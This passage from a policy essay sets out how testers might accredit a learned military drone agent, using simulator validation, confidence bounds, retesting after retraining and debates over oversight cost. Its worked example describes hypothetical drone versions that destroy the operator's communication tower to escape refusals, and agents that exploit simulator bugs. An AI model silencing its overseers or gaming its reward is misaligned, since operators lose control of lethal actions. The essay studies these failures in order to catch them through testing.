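Suppose developers seek accreditation for version 7 of Hamilton's drone for daylight attacks over desert. Each mission has eight missile sites, the drone may fire unless it receives a refusal, and the operator refuses each site with 5 percent probability. The request names version 7, its flight computer and the testers' own simulator. It defines failure as striking a site that the operator would refuse, or taking any action that stops the operator's orders from arriving. The testers write down the operator's answers before each simulated mission.

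In the developers' simulator, version 7 succeeds in 920 missions out of 1,000. In the testers' simulator, it succeeds in 810. The testers find in the logs that the drone flies through one valley in 400 of the missions in each simulator. All 400 succeed in the developers' simulator but only 290 in the testers', which accounts for the whole difference. The testers cannot yet tell which simulator is wrong, so they fly a real aircraft through the valley and find that a radar of the enemy type can detect it. The developers correct their simulator and train version 8.

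The testers must count the versions they have examined. If each faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and the developers submit ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Next the testers train disposable agents in their own simulator. Some learn to exploit a simulator bug and fly straight through a bridge, so the testers fix the bug and validate that part of the simulator again. Others learn to destroy the communication tower, which a real drone could also do. To find out whether version 8 has learned this too, the testers vary the number of refusals from zero to eight. Version 8 attacks the tower whenever the operator refuses three or more sites. With ordinary operators, that would happen in about one mission out of 170, so 100 random missions would miss it more often than not.

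The testers then repeat the situation on a live range, with dummy weapons and a mock tower. Version 8 attacks in nine of ten flights. Even if it had attacked in none, the testers could not have dismissed the simulated result, because ten flights without an attack show with 95 percent confidence only that it attacks in fewer than 26 percent of such missions.

The developers change the reward so that a strike earns points only if the prewritten answers permit it, and silencing the operator no longer raises the score. They train version 9, and it leaves the tower alone in the same tests. It then flies 3,000 simulated missions with an ordinary mix of conditions, and 300 live ones, without a failure.

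If the simulator contains every trigger, the testers can now report with 95 percent confidence that version 9 fails in fewer than one in 1,000 missions. The live missions support only a claim of fewer than one in 100, but that claim doesn't depend on the simulator. For a fleet that flies 1,000 missions a month, the first limit means an average of up to one failure a month, and the second means up to ten. The official who approves the drone can see how much of the claim depends on the simulator and can ask whether run-time limits would prevent the worst outcomes.

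A month later the developers retrain the drone to fly better in rain, producing version 10. The rules agreed beforehand require repeating all the simulated tests after any change to the weights. The testers repeat the live flights only if version 10 responds differently to refusals or shows a new strategy. At the speed of the military simulator described earlier, 3,000 missions would take less than 40 minutes, while 300 live missions at ten a day would take a month. Skipping the live flights saves that time, but it relies on a judgment that two versions that act alike in simulation will also act alike elsewhere. The squadron keeps version 9 until the testers finish.

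Monitoring then shows that operators in the field are refusing 10 percent of sites instead of 5. Missions with three or more refusals now occur about once in 26 missions, more than six times as often as before. Version 9 has not misbehaved in its 300 live missions, but only about two of them would have included that many refusals, so they provide little evidence of how it behaves in such missions. The testers need to recalculate the bound for the new mix, and probably fly more missions with several refusals.

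### The dispute over cost and speed

The example needs a separate simulator, disposable agents and at least a month of live flying for a policy that may soon be out of date. The F-35's simulator alone delayed a production decision by years. Delay can also lead to deaths if troops have to fight without a system that would have protected them. GAO reported that in June 2025 the department expected 79 of its major programs to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019.

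The department's leaders have prioritized speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) called for an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects. Each has one accountable leader, an aggressive timeline and monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to discover and test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management. Both could easily involve the types of AI that Manual 5000.101 excludes. A November 2025 memorandum had already ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

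Supporters of this approach can argue that giving a system to real units early exposes problems that a long accreditation would miss. The drone-boat accidents partly support this argument, since the first revealed a fault nobody had thought to simulate. But that accident also nearly killed a captain, and learning from accidents would be more dangerous with an armed drone.

In its December 2025 audit, GAO said that tests frequently expose unrealistic plans that program managers made years earlier, though managers often blame program delays on the problems found in testing. GAO wanted testers involved from the start, repeated rounds of testing, shared digital models and regular feedback from users. It found that policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department fully agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly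 agreed with five and rejected one. GAO did not assess whether the department's new plans for faster acquisition would solve these problems.

Involving testers early matters particularly for learned agents. At the beginning, they can reserve a simulator for testing with little extra effort. Once developers have trained in every available simulator, someone has to build another for testing. Testers who join early could also watch the agent's strategies change during training, when the reward is easiest to correct.

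More rules will not help if nobody has time to apply them. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department oversees Responsible AI, its program for making AI safe and trustworthy. The office in charge had trouble coordinating with the military services and finding staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, when the department counted 378 uses of AI. Much of the work falls to the services, which don't always do it. According to EconoTimes, respondents for four of the ten projects GAO surveyed said that no project requirement matched the Responsible AI principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) also reports that officials admitted projects do not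 always follow the guidelines closely.

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standardized framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That framework could include the seven requirements, scaled to the harm an agent could do. Every program could name the version, count failed attempts and state assumptions, because these steps add almost no work. A second simulator and hundreds of live flights make sense for an armed drone but make little sense for an unarmed decoy that a reliable geofence keeps over an empty range. If officials waive a requirement in an emergency, a record of what they skipped would at least let commanders see which risks they are taking.

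Commanders could also get a useful system sooner by fielding it in stages. The drone might begin in a mode where it can fire only after the operator approves. Silencing the operator would end its attacks, and each mission would add live evidence about its navigation, sensors and radio. But even a thousand missions without misbehavior in that mode would not show how the drone behaves once it may fire unless the operator vetoes the shot, so testers would have to accredit that use separately.
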